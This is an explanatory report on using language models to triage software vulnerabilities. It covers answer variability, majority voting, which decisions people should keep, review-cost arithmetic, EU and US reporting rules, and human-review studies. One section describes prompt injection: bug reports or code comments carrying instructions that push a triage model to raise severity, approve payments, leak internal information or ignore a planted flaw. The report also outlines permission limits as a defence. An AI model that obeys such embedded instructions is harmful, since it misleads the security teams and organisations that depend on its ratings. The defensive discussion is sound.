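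Models can look up some facts too. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a report about file permissions that leaves unclear whether an attack could come over a network. The reader can tell that it could after learning that the affected program synchronises files with a cloud server. The paper's system uses one model to collect such background and another to rate the flaw. The system cannot find facts that nobody has written down, such as how closely a particular hospital monitors its pumps, unless someone connects it to a person who knows.

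None of these studies compares analysts who are accountable for their ratings with analysts who are not, so they don't show whether accountability makes ratings more reliable. It plausibly does, because a named analyst who has to defend a rating has a reason to check it, and an employer can discipline or retrain someone who is careless.

There is better evidence that models share mistakes, as they did on availability in Jafarikhah and colleagues' study. All eight of Feng and colleagues' older models also got the scope of the Microsoft Word flaw wrong, whereas about 60% of Wunder and colleagues' participants chose the right scope for a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat. A second analyst would thus often have caught the first one's mistake, but a second model would not have helped. A popular model could therefore delay the handling of the same flaw in every organisation that uses it, but nobody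 has measured this across real queues.

Human analysts' errors are not fully independent either. For the two cross-site scripting flaws, the correct scope was "changed", but about 60% of participants chose "unchanged", so a majority vote would have been wrong both times. Teams that copied the NVD's scores for two decades also copied its errors. Those scores were public, so a software maker could challenge a wrong one. A model's rating usually stays inside the organisation that ran it, so outsiders who know the software better cannot correct it.

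## Why do the answers change, and can settings or repeated runs fix it?

A model's answers change partly because the software picks its words at random, and partly because of changes in the server load, the files an agent opens, the prompt or the model version. Teams can control much of this, especially if they run the model on their own machines. They may then get the same answer every time, but it can still be wrong. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer helps only with findings that the model usually gets right, so it doesn't correct a tendency to over-rate vulnerabilities.

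### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random using these probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

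Suppose a model is rating the privileges needed to attack the document server, and at temperature 1 it gives "none" a 70% chance and "low" 30%. At 0.7, the temperature that Al Haddad and colleagues used, "none" has a 77% chance. At 0.2 it has a 99% chance, and at 0 the software always picks it. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a chosen level. With top-p at 0.6, only "none" remains.

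When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning often determines the rating before the model states it. For example, a rating of "low" is nearly certain once the reasoning contains "the attacker needs an account", but a randomly sampled word several sentences earlier may have led to that statement.

The draws come from a formula, so a team can repeat them by fixing the formula's starting number, the seed. This reproduces an answer only if the model, the prompt and the underlying arithmetic also stay the same (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

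Some providers no longer offer these settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature or top-p can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. According to an error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gpt-5-mini accepts only the default temperature of 1. The ten Pillow runs used gpt-5-mini, so ordinary random sampling presumably caused some of those flips.

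### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but not the rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,230 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds away each 4 and gets 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,240.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the changing answers to batch size. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the additions. The same batch gives the same result every time, but customers can't see or control one another's requests, so the variation looks random to them. Many engineers had blamed the chip's processor cores for finishing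 in an unpredictable order.

The company sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

Most such changes affect only the wording, but some affect the result. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) varied only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%).

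Servers also save time through prefix caching. When two prompts begin with the same instructions, the server reuses stored intermediate results for that part. The cache doesn't store answers, but using it can still change them, because the server may have added numbers in a different order for the stored results than it would when recomputing them.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of prefix caching on 80 multi-step tasks, using models small enough to run on one graphics card. Requests went in one at a time at temperature 0, so load could not vary. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token across ten set-ups. Turning it on changed the course of 36% to 91% of tasks, depending on the set-up. Two runs with caching on also differed from each other in 9% to 78% of tasks, because the server still held results from earlier work. When the researchers restored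 the same stored state before each run, this variation disappeared.

Compressing the model made the effect larger. For one model, prefix caching changed the output on 37% of tasks at the usual 16-bit precision and 83% at four bits. Software makers that keep unpublished reports on their own machines often use compressed models. Triage systems also tend to begin every prompt with the same rules, so the answer on one report may depend slightly on which reports came before. There is no sign that this makes answers worse on average. On 500 maths problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

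### Agents, prompts and new versions

An agent chooses what to look at next, so one different word can lead it to different evidence. Hydari and Iqbal describe a loop in which the model writes text, software turns the text into an action such as opening a file, and the result goes into the next prompt. On the document server, one run might search the code for "login" and find the function that checks accounts, while another might search for "download" and never see that check. Both runs could reason correctly from what they had read and still rate privileges differently. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, the first difference typically came within the first four of about ten requests, which left most of the run for it to grow.

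Setting a seed can't keep a web page unchanged or prevent a time-out. Some of these changes are welcome. If the flaw appears in KEV overnight, the next run should give a new answer, which doesn't count as a flip because the input has changed.

The prompt can change a model's answer even when the evidence stays the same. *PromptAudit* (Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2026) tested five prompting methods on five open-weight models, using 6,074 code samples from 1,000 CVEs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning worked best overall, but an adaptive version of that method often made models miss more vulnerable code. Even small changes in wording can matter. In the test on agent skills, rewording the prompt changed more verdicts than running the same prompt again.

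The provider may also replace the model. If a team requests a model by a general name instead of an exact version, its ratings can shift even though the team has changed nothing.

### How a small change crosses a threshold

The document server's score falls from 7.5 to between 5.3 and 6.5, below a cut-off of 7.0, if a run rates any one of attack vector, attack complexity, privileges, user interaction or confidentiality one step milder. A flaw that scores 9.8 stays at 8.1 or above after any single such change.

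A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that word can determine whether a flaw is repaired this week or next month. Flaws near the cut-off between the two are the most likely to be affected, and moving the cut-off only changes which flaws those are.

### What each control fixes

Pinning the version stops the model from changing without notice. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the model behind an exact ID stays the same for the lifetime of that ID, but the guarantee excludes the shorter aliases accepted for some earlier models. Pinning doesn't prevent variation caused by random sampling or server load, and it works only until the model retires. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before a public model retires. On 30 September 2026, the company announced that Claude Sonnet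 4.5 would retire on 30 November, which gave teams two months to test whether a replacement would rate their findings differently.

Batch-independent computation keeps the rounding consistent by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the load. With it, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The early versions were slow. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow a whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this was why people used the technique mainly for debugging and verification.

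The slowdown has since shrunk. By November Xin and colleagues had built a version that took 4% to 17% longer per token than a standard server, while the repeatable modes built into two popular server programs took between 1.7 and 10 times as long. The guarantee covers one software version and one configuration, so an upgrade can still change answers. This approach is mainly an option for teams that run their own models because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, customers of hosted services usually can't control these details.

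Even a perfectly repeatable server can give arbitrary answers in close cases. If "none" and "low" are almost equally likely, the server will return the same rating every time, but incidental details of the arithmetic determine which one. A second report of the same flaw in slightly different words may get the other rating.

A team can also store each answer and return it whenever the same report comes in again. This prevents the answer from changing for an identical input, and it saves money. However, a wrong first answer stays until somebody deletes it. Stored answers about exploitation also go out of date, so they need an expiry date.

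Feng and colleagues recommend asking for separate ratings and calculating the score in ordinary software, which removes arithmetic errors. The ratings can still change, but the team can see which one did. A reviewer who sees that privileges changed from none to low knows what to check in the report, which wouldn't be clear from a score that changed from 7.5 to 6.5. The same applies to the four SSVC decision points.

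The model should also be able to answer "undetermined". The team can then apply one written policy to missing facts, such as always assuming the worst reasonable case, instead of relying on the model's guess in each run. In Feng and colleagues' four test reports, Claude Haiku 5.5 marked 10 ratings "undetermined" on the original text and 26 after another model had rewritten the reports as forms.

Requiring evidence means making the model quote the sentence or line of code behind each rating. Software can check that the quotation exists, and could flag a high confidentiality rating that rests only on a phrase like "could lead to". Feng and colleagues treat such checks as an open problem, partly because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Evidence doesn't guarantee consistency either. Wu and colleagues required structured evidence for every verdict on Pillow, including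 how data reached the suspicious line and what checks protected it, but hundreds of verdicts still flipped.

### What voting can and cannot do

Majority voting moves the result towards the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. The usual argument for voting assumes that runs are independent and that each is right with probability 0.8. The probability of a correct majority is then 0.896 with three runs (0.8³ = 0.512 for all three being right, plus 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384 for exactly two) and 0.942 with five. For a finding that the model gets right only 40% of the time, that probability falls to 0.352 with three runs and 0.317 with five.

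An accuracy of 80% across many findings doesn't show which of these calculations applies. The table gives three ways a model could reach 80%.

| How the model reaches 80% | One run | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every finding has an 80% chance | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| Four in five always right, the rest always wrong | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Two thirds always right, the rest with a 40% chance | 80.0% | 78.4% | 77.2% |

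The first row is too optimistic for triage, because every run uses the same report, and a missing fact or misleading sentence can affect them all. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* estimates how far repeated runs depart from independence. On the usual definition, its figure (κ ≈ 6.8) corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 between runs. With an average accuracy of 80%, a majority vote of three runs would then be correct 86.5% of the time, and a vote of five 89.3%. These numbers are only a rough guide, since the paper's benchmark tests detection rather than triage and uses flaws that models find inconsistently.

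Verdicts within a single run can also depend on one another. Wu and colleagues had gpt-5-mini judge the Pillow candidates in small groups that shared a file and a rule. The 509 candidates that flipped came from only 153 of the 1,345 groups, and candidates in the same group tended to flip together (correlation 0.71, versus about zero between groups). Five accepted findings from one file may therefore reflect one judgement, so a team should not count them as independent evidence.

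Voting across repeated runs doesn't correct over-rating, because most of those errors are in the same direction. Suppose the correct score is 6.5 and five runs return 6.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 8.6. The most common score and the middle score are both 7.5. A panel of different models may do no better, because different models often make the same mistakes. Clearer rules or scored examples might reduce the bias.

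Voting may also produce no verdict. Camarato and colleagues found that self-consistency (sampling several answers and taking the most common) made models abstain far too often. Someone still has to look at any finding left without a verdict.

### Escalating if any run says "urgent"

A team can instead escalate a finding whenever at least one run flags it as urgent. Suppose 20 of 1,000 findings are urgent, and each run independently has an 80% chance of flagging an urgent finding and a 5% chance of flagging any other.

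| Rule | Urgent findings missed | Findings escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 4.0 | 65 |
| Majority of three | 2.1 | 25 |
| Any of three | 0.2 | 160 |
| Majority of five | 1.2 | 20 |
| Any of five | Under 0.1 | 242 |

The majority rule reduces both missed cases and workload. The "any" rule almost eliminates missed cases, but with three runs about 140 of the 160 escalated findings are false alarms.

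Hard cases strengthen the argument for the "any" rule. If the model marks a particular urgent finding as urgent in only 40% of runs, a majority vote over three runs will miss it 65% of the time, while the "any" rule will miss it 22% of the time. Neither rule will catch a finding that the model never marks as urgent.

The extra workload may also be smaller than in the table, because runs often repeat the same false alarms. In the Pillow test, a single run reported an average of 134 locations, while the combined list had about 184 after three runs, about 208 after five and 243 after ten. Three runs therefore lengthened the list by 37%, whereas in the table they more than double it. The ten-run list also contained more of the known vulnerabilities than a typical single run did.

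Repeated runs of a small model can cost less than one run of a large one. Five Pillow runs with gpt-5-mini cost about $805, at about $161 each, while one run with GPT-5.5 cost $900. Mixing cheap models may save more. In *Silent Failures*, repeated scans with the strongest single-pass model cost $41 to reach an 80% chance of finding at least 45 of the 50 flaws, while scans with a group of cheap models cost less than $1. That target ignores false alarms, so a group that raised far more of them would look just as good.

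The "any" rule makes most sense where a miss is much worse than a false alarm and the model rarely raises false alarms. This may be true when the model is looking for signs that attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The rule works poorly for severity, because a model that often over-rates findings will call most of them High at least once in five runs, and the queue will no longer separate the severe findings from the rest.

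### Whether disagreement reveals mistakes

If two runs disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so a team could use disagreement to choose which findings a person should review. This method may still miss most of the errors.

Suppose each run is wrong on 20% of findings and two runs disagree on 10%. The first run is wrong in half of the disagreements, which accounts for 5 percentage points of its 20% error rate. The other 15 points come from findings where both runs agree on the wrong answer. The first run is three times as likely to be wrong where the runs disagree (50%) as where they agree (15 out of 90, or 17%), but a team that rechecked only the disagreements would find just a quarter of its errors. A team needs only its own model's error rate and rate of disagreement to make the same calculation.

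The best published evidence is indirect. Wu and colleagues found that 73% of the Pillow locations with several "bug" verdicts within one run appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of those with only one. Agreement within a run therefore helps predict which findings will recur, but nobody has confirmed most of those locations, so the result doesn't show that the stable ones are real bugs.

Snyk's test of Claude on JavaScript code comes closer to measuring correctness because it compared the findings with those of Snyk's own scanner. About 86% of the findings that appeared in all five runs matched the scanner's, compared with at most 23% of those that appeared only once. The true difference is probably smaller, since the test counted repeats more strictly for unmatched findings, and the scanner can also be wrong.

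Both tests concern whether a flaw exists. No one seems to have published a test of whether disagreement predicts errors in CVSS ratings or SSVC actions. Al Haddad and colleagues could run one on their existing data.

Unanimous answers can be wrong. In Snyk's test, all 25 Claude runs reported a SQL injection in code that never sent the query to a database. A team that rechecked only disagreements would have accepted that finding.

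## Which triage decisions should stay with a person?

A person should decide whether to close a finding, lower the priority of one that could do serious damage, order an emergency patch or notify a regulator. A model can usually merge duplicates and raise priorities by itself, as long as somebody monitors how many findings it raises. The two groups of decisions differ in how much harm a mistake does and whether anybody is likely to notice it in time. The main EU and US rules in force at the end of 2026 do not appear to require human judgement for any of these decisions, although they make the consequences of some mistakes more serious.

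### How much to automate

Tod Beardsley, a former head of vulnerability response at CISA, argues in runZero's *LLMs are dual use, so use them* that teams have to automate intake because people can't keep up. He wants models to sort incoming reports and recognise duplicates, since widely available tools keep finding the same bugs. He expects the models to make mistakes and does not propose removing people.

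Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, describes a VulnCheck service that produces SSVC decisions for about 90% of CVEs with no manual assessment. These decisions cover public facts about a flaw, such as whether attackers are exploiting it, but they do not settle whether a particular organisation can ignore it.

The argument for automating triage is the volume of reports. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) repeats figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue. Microsoft now receives around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before, and 24% of them describe nothing that needs fixing. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist, so these reports take at least 2,400 hours a month, or full-time work for about 15 people. The share was once as high as 42%, but at the old volume that would have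 taken only about 420 hours a month.

In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, written for Google's security consultancy Mandiant, Czarniak (2026) proposes that people review only the findings that pass an automatic test. The model must write a program that tries to prove the flaw, and software runs it in an isolated environment. The software discards findings that fail, and an engineer checks whether the remaining flaws matter, because agents often prove real flaws in code that nobody can reach. Czarniak's reason is that models produce findings faster than engineers can review them, and a team that has to read every alert will burn out or stop paying attention.

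This approach works well for memory errors, where a crash confirms the flaw. It works poorly for access control, because a failed test may mean either that the flaw doesn't exist or that the model wrote a poor test, and Czarniak acknowledges that the model cannot reliably tell which. The source of the finding also matters. If a company's own agent raised a suspicion and software discards it, the company is roughly where it would have been without the agent. If an outsider reported the flaw, the company has ignored a warning, and the outsider still knows how to exploit the flaw.

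Elastic wants a person to approve every consequential step, including replying to the reporter and opening a ticket for the fix. The company writes that it isn't "comfortable with an AI system autonomously closing or triaging bug bounty reports". It uses Claude to prepare an analysis so that an engineer can decide in minutes. But HackerOne's AI screens the reports first, and only those it passes on reach Elastic's system. Elastic does not say who, if anyone, checks the rest.

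Beardsley and Elastic could probably agree on a system. Their main disagreement is with Czarniak, over whether software may close a finding that nobody has read.

### What each mistake costs

| Decision | Result of a mistake | Who might notice | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two reports | A separate flaw disappears into an old ticket | The second reporter | Model, keeping both reports |
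| Raise priority | Engineers lose some hours | The engineer who picks it up | Model, with a limit on numbers |
| Lower priority | The repair comes late | Perhaps nobody before an attack | Person, if the possible damage is serious |
| Close a finding | The repair never comes | A persistent reporter, if there is one | Person |
| Order an emergency patch | Equipment stops, or evidence of a break-in is lost | Everyone, but too late | Person |
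| Notify a regulator | Authorities act on a false alarm, or a deadline passes | The authorities | Person |

Closing a finding needs more care than raising its priority, because a wrongly closed finding leaves the queue and nobody has a reason to open it again. An engineer who picks up a wrongly raised finding will soon see that it can wait. A bug bounty reporter may object to a closure, but a scanner finding has no reporter to object, and many scanners hide a finding once somebody has dismissed it. Nobody seems to have published how often teams revisit closed findings, so the size of this problem is unknown. Lowering a priority has a similar effect, since the finding may not reach the top of the queue for months.

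Ellis helped to build the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, which designed its queues to avoid wrong dismissals above almost all else. He says a false alarm wastes an hour, while a wrong dismissal loses the bug and the goodwill of the person who reported it, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, but it requires a skilled person to spend time on every plausible report, which worked only while plausible but wrong reports were rare.

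Too many false alarms also cause misses. Suppose ten findings this week are truly urgent and a team can investigate 40. If the model marks 40 as urgent, including the ten, the team catches them all. If it marks 200, including the ten, without ranking them, the team can investigate only a fifth and misses about eight of the ten, even though the model didn't under-rate any of them. The result could be worse, because people who have just dismissed 30 false alarms may check the next finding less carefully. Raising a finding's priority is therefore safe to automate only while the team can investigate everything the model marks as urgent. Beyond that point, a person has to decide what to investigate first.

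Merging duplicates is more than clerical work because it closes one of two reports. If the closed report describes a different flaw in the same function, that flaw stays open after the first is repaired. A team can catch this by keeping the closed report's demonstration and running it against the repaired version. Czarniak recommends rerunning demonstrations to check that a patch works, and the same step would expose a wrong merge.

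An emergency patch can destroy evidence as well as interrupt a service. If attackers are already inside, restarting the machine wipes any traces they left in its memory. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that, in the most dangerous cases, CISA advises federal agencies to collect the evidence before patching, and to do both within 24 hours of the flaw's entry in KEV. A model that installs patches as soon as it rates a flaw Act would patch before anyone had collected the evidence.

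A vulnerability can be closed without any judgement if a query of the organisation's inventory shows that it doesn't run the affected product. Czarniak warns that these inventories go out of date, so even these closures can be mistaken.

### When a review pays for itself

A simple rule shows when a person should check a model's decision. Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong, L the average loss if a wrong decision stands, c the cost of a review, and r the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches.

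- Expected cost without review: pL
- Expected cost with review: c + p(1 − r)L

Human review lowers the expected cost of a decision when p > c/(rL), where p is the probability that the model's decision is wrong, c is the cost of a review, r is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from an uncaught error. If a review costs $50, an uncaught error costs $100,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the threshold is 50 / (0.8 × 100,000) = 0.0625%, or one wrong decision in 1,600.

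The $50 is realistic, since checking a finding costs about $36 in Contrast Security's example. The models' error rates are far above the threshold. In the rough estimate from Elastic's sample, 19 of the system's 210 rejections were wrong, or 9%. On these numbers, a person should read every rejection.

The same arithmetic gives the opposite answer for raising a priority. If a wrongly raised priority wastes $100 of an engineer's time, checking each raised finding before it joins the urgent list would save money only if the model were wrong more than 50 / (0.8 × 100) = 62.5% of the time. This calculation leaves out the crowding described above, which makes each false alarm more expensive when the list is already too long.

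The weak point of the rule is L. Most wrongly closed flaws cause no loss because nobody attacks them, so L averages many harmless cases with a few very large losses. Suppose a break-in would cost $5 million. For an ordinary flaw, VulnCheck's average chance of exploitation anywhere is 1.4%. If we assume a 10% chance that attackers then use the flaw successfully against this organisation, L is $7,000. For a flaw under active attack on a server that anyone can reach, an assumed 30% chance of a break-in makes L $1.5 million.

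| Wrong decision | L | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a finding that could wait | $100 | 62.5% |
| Closing an ordinary flaw | $7,000 | 0.89% |
| Closing the flaw in the first example | $100,000 | 0.0625% |
| Closing a flaw under attack on an exposed server | $1.5 million | 0.0042% |

The last two closures in the table differ by a factor of 15, and the ordinary flaw and the one under attack differ by a factor of more than 200. All these figures rest on guesses about the organisation. Czarniak notes that expressing such risks in money requires accurate, constantly updated financial data, which many companies struggle to maintain.

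Czarniak suggests a score from 0 to 100 that a team can calculate without knowing L. In the sample weighting, technical severity counts for 20%, the importance and exposure of the system for 40%, and the threat from attackers for 40%. The document server's CVSS score of 7.5 becomes 75. If the server faces the internet, holds customer data and is under attack, the score is 0.2 × 75 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 95. If the server is internal and holds nothing sensitive, and an attack is theoretical and highly complex, the score is 0.2 × 75 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 25 = 35. The score can't replace L in the formula, but a team can use it to put closures in a sensible order for review.

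The cost of a review is also less certain than it looks. When a team is short-staffed, reviewing one finding takes time from another, so a review may cost far more than the engineer's pay. If that time could have prevented an expected loss of $1,000 elsewhere, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.0625% to 1.25%. This is a good argument for automating low-stakes decisions, although a 9% error rate would still be well above the threshold.

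A team can also make wrong closures less harmful. Suppose software compares closed findings with KEV every day, reopens any match, and so catches nine in ten harmful mistakes before they do damage. L falls from $100,000 to $10,000 and the threshold rises to 0.625%. This check works only for flaws that have a CVE, so it won't catch a wrongly closed private report to a software maker, because the flaw gets a CVE only if somebody takes the report seriously.

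### Sending the doubtful cases to an expert

The rule needs a separate estimate of p for each finding, because an average error rate can't show which closures to read. The model's own confidence is one possible estimate. *Expert-in-the-Loop Systems* (Farr, Talty and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference 2025) tested this idea in a simulation. GPT-4o labelled 1,096 Python functions as vulnerable or safe, and about 10% of them were vulnerable. The researchers then sent a share of the functions to a simulated expert, either at random or starting with those the model was least confident about. The table gives the F1 scores when the prompt included ten examples of various weakness types.

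| Share sent to the expert | Chosen at random | Least confident first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 10% | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| 25% | 0.372 | 0.457 |
| 50% | 0.588 | 0.771 |
| 75% | 0.815 | 0.935 |

If functions were selected at random, the expert would have to read about 70% of them to match what confidence-based selection achieves with half. On a smaller set of 606 functions, with examples of the same type of weakness in the prompt, the scores when the expert read half were 0.581 and 0.761.

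Without examples in the prompt, selecting cases by the model's confidence was no better than selecting them at random. The two methods tied at 50%, and at 75% random selection was slightly better, 0.640 against 0.601. Routing by confidence helps only if the model has enough information about the task for low confidence to indicate a likely error.

The simulated expert never makes a mistake, so these scores are upper limits. The task also involved only classifying code, not interpreting an outsider's report. GPT-4o is now an old model, and on its own it performed too poorly at this task for any team to have trusted it with half of the cases.

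The confidence scores cannot serve as p in the break-even rule because they greatly understated the chance of error. Farr and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the log probabilities of the model's two most likely answers, and the gap was commonly between 10 and 20. A gap of 10 means that the model gave its first answer about 22,000 times the probability of its second, yet the model's F1 was only 0.183. The scores could still rank cases by uncertainty.

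The method may also work less well for models that reason before they answer, because the reasoning often settles the rating before the final answer, which looks certain even if the reasoning is wrong. Disagreement between runs is another possible sign that a rating is uncertain, but it can't reveal errors that the model repeats in every run.

Measures of a model's confidence don't account for how much harm a missed flaw would do. A model may be quite sure that a flaw in a hospital's medication system is harmless, but a person should still review its decision to close the finding. It makes more sense to send people every finding where a miss would be very harmful, and to use confidence to choose which of the rest they review.

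### Reports that try to sway the model

The model reads reports written by strangers together with the team's own instructions, and it can't always tell the two apart. A report may therefore include instructions telling the model to raise the severity, approve a payment or reveal internal information, for example. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its triage system because anyone who can submit a report can try it.

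Source code can contain the same kind of text. Czarniak warns that a comment in a program, or in a component from another supplier, could include an instruction for an agent to ignore a vulnerability. A dishonest reporter usually wants a finding to look worse than it is, but someone who has planted a flaw wants the model to close the finding, which is another reason not to let a model close findings by itself.

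No filter is likely to catch every such attempt, so the main defence is to limit what the model can do. Elastic's model never holds the key to the company's HackerOne account. It writes its analysis to storage, and separate software posts it as an internal comment for an engineer. One temporary machine reads the report and never runs code, while another runs the demonstration with no access to past reports and normally no internet access. Elastic fixes the model's instructions when it builds the machines, so a series of misleading reports cannot gradually change them. The company plans to feed engineers' decisions back into the system, which could weaken this protection if a misleading report also fools the engineer.

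Limited permissions stop a manipulated model from acting, but it can still give a bad recommendation. Elastic's second review may catch the problem, but it is based on the same report, so the same text might skew it too. A reasonable set of permissions, based on the table of decisions above, lets the model comment, link duplicates and raise priorities, but gives it no technical means to close a report, pay a reporter, publish details or install a patch.

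### What the law requires

Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the law at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty covers products already on the market, including those the maker no longer supports, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

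Triage determines when the 24 hours begin. Under the Commission's guidance, which is not binding, a company becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it a "reasonable degree of certainty" that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains that a new CVE in a component does not start the 24 hours by itself. The company must promptly assess whether its product contains the vulnerable code, whether attackers can reach it there and whether they are exploiting it. A published exploit is not enough to start the 24 hours if nobody has seen an attack. A model that dismisses a customer's complaint about an attack could delay this assessment, and the company might then have to explain the delay to a regulator.

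Neither the Commission's summary nor these readings of its guidance mention a requirement that a human make the assessment. A person has to send the notification, because the EU's reporting platform doesn't let a company's software submit one, but that person may be copying a model's conclusion.

It is less clear when a company becomes aware if a model makes the first assessment. Suppose a model flags a flaw as being exploited on Saturday night, and nobody reads its output until Monday. The company might date its awareness to Monday, while a regulator might date it to Saturday. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), the platform does not record when a company became aware, so the company has to prove it from its own records. The company should therefore log both times and have someone check such alerts at weekends.

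US federal agencies must meet new repair deadlines from 7 December 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases them on four questions: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies must fix flaws with the most dangerous combinations of answers within three days and check for intruders, while some low-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. Agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities.

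None of the four questions requires a person to answer it. CISA says it publishes answers to all but the first for every CVE, but Garrity put coverage at 45.8% on the day CISA issued the directive. VulnCheck sells the missing answers, so it gains from pointing out the gap. The missing answers concern automation and technical impact, and even the best model in the main SSVC study often got those wrong. Newer models may do better, but a wrong answer to either question can now give an agency the wrong legal deadline.

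Agencies have to decide for themselves whether a system counts as exposed, and the answer is not always obvious. runZero asks whether a server behind a firewall becomes exposed when somebody discovers a flaw that could make the firewall let all traffic through. Neither a model nor a person can look up the answer, so an agency needs a written policy.

Cloud companies that serve the US government face matching rules from FedRAMP, the programme that certifies them. The rules take effect on the same day, and companies that do not follow them will lose their certification after a grace period that ends on 7 March 2027, according to a notice from FedRAMP (2026). FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires a company to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless it has evidence that they can't. Requiring evidence for the less severe answer is also a sensible rule when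 a model proposes lowering a priority.

FedRAMP accepts that most flaws found by traditional scanning are unlikely to be exploitable, so companies will dismiss many of them. But a company that does this recklessly or deliberately risks its certification. The rules don't require a person to make each rating, and FedRAMP encourages agencies to process the reports automatically. Still, if a company's model dismissed thousands of findings and nobody checked even a sample, the company would probably struggle to show that it had considered them carefully.

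## Does human review catch the model's mistakes?

Human review catches only some of the model's mistakes. In the two studies that allow a count, people corrected between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers they saw. Wrong advice did the most damage when it described something as harmless. In vulnerability triage, that mistake leads to a real finding being closed.

There is little evidence on whether human review catches a model's mistakes in vulnerability triage. Ullah and colleagues think the field still needs three studies, including a test of whether a model's explanations change analysts' decisions. Two papers from 2026 come close to such a test. Most of the other evidence concerns phishing emails, network alerts or medicine.

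### Judging vulnerabilities with a model's help

Pan and colleagues built a system that gives evidence for each CVSS rating, and asked eight security practitioners to check its output for 40 vulnerabilities with eight ratings each, or 320 ratings. For each rating, the practitioners saw the vulnerability report, the CVSS standard, the model's rating and its evidence, then chose a rating themselves. The model was wrong on 36 ratings when measured against the NVD, and the practitioners corrected 12 of them.

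Pan and colleagues attribute 18 of the 24 uncorrected errors to reports that lacked a necessary fact or to doubtful NVD ratings. If those 18 are excluded, the practitioners corrected two thirds of the errors. The team concludes that its system is unlikely to mislead analysts. The test can't establish that, because nobody rated the same flaws without seeing the model's answer, and an unaided analyst might have got some of the 24 right.

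The other paper, *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026), describes a system in which a scanner reports a possible flaw and a model explains the finding but may not give its own verdict. The 24 participants, 14 of whom had never used such a scanner, had to decide which findings were real. Half the findings were false alarms. Each participant used both an older version of the explanations and a redesigned one.

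Participants were right 46% of the time with the older version and 53% with the new one, counting "unsure" as wrong. The difference could easily be due to chance. Excluding "unsure" answers, the figures were 56% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The median time was 3.5 minutes per finding.

Both versions contained explanations, so this comparison can't show whether explanations help. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 20 students and professionals, compared GPT-4's explanations with a scanner's standard messages. Participants who started with the explanations were right 52% of the time with them and 56% with the standard messages. For those who started with the standard messages, the figures were 30% with the explanations and 24% with the standard messages. Neither difference was statistically significant, yet 13 of the 20 preferred the explanations, so a team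 can't judge a review tool by whether its analysts like it.

### When the model wrongly says "harmless"

The largest controlled study of security analysts is Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In it, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group saw the verdicts of Microsoft's AI agent with a short reason for each, and another worked without the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Microsoft planted two wrong verdicts in each queue, with invented reasons that fitted the emails.

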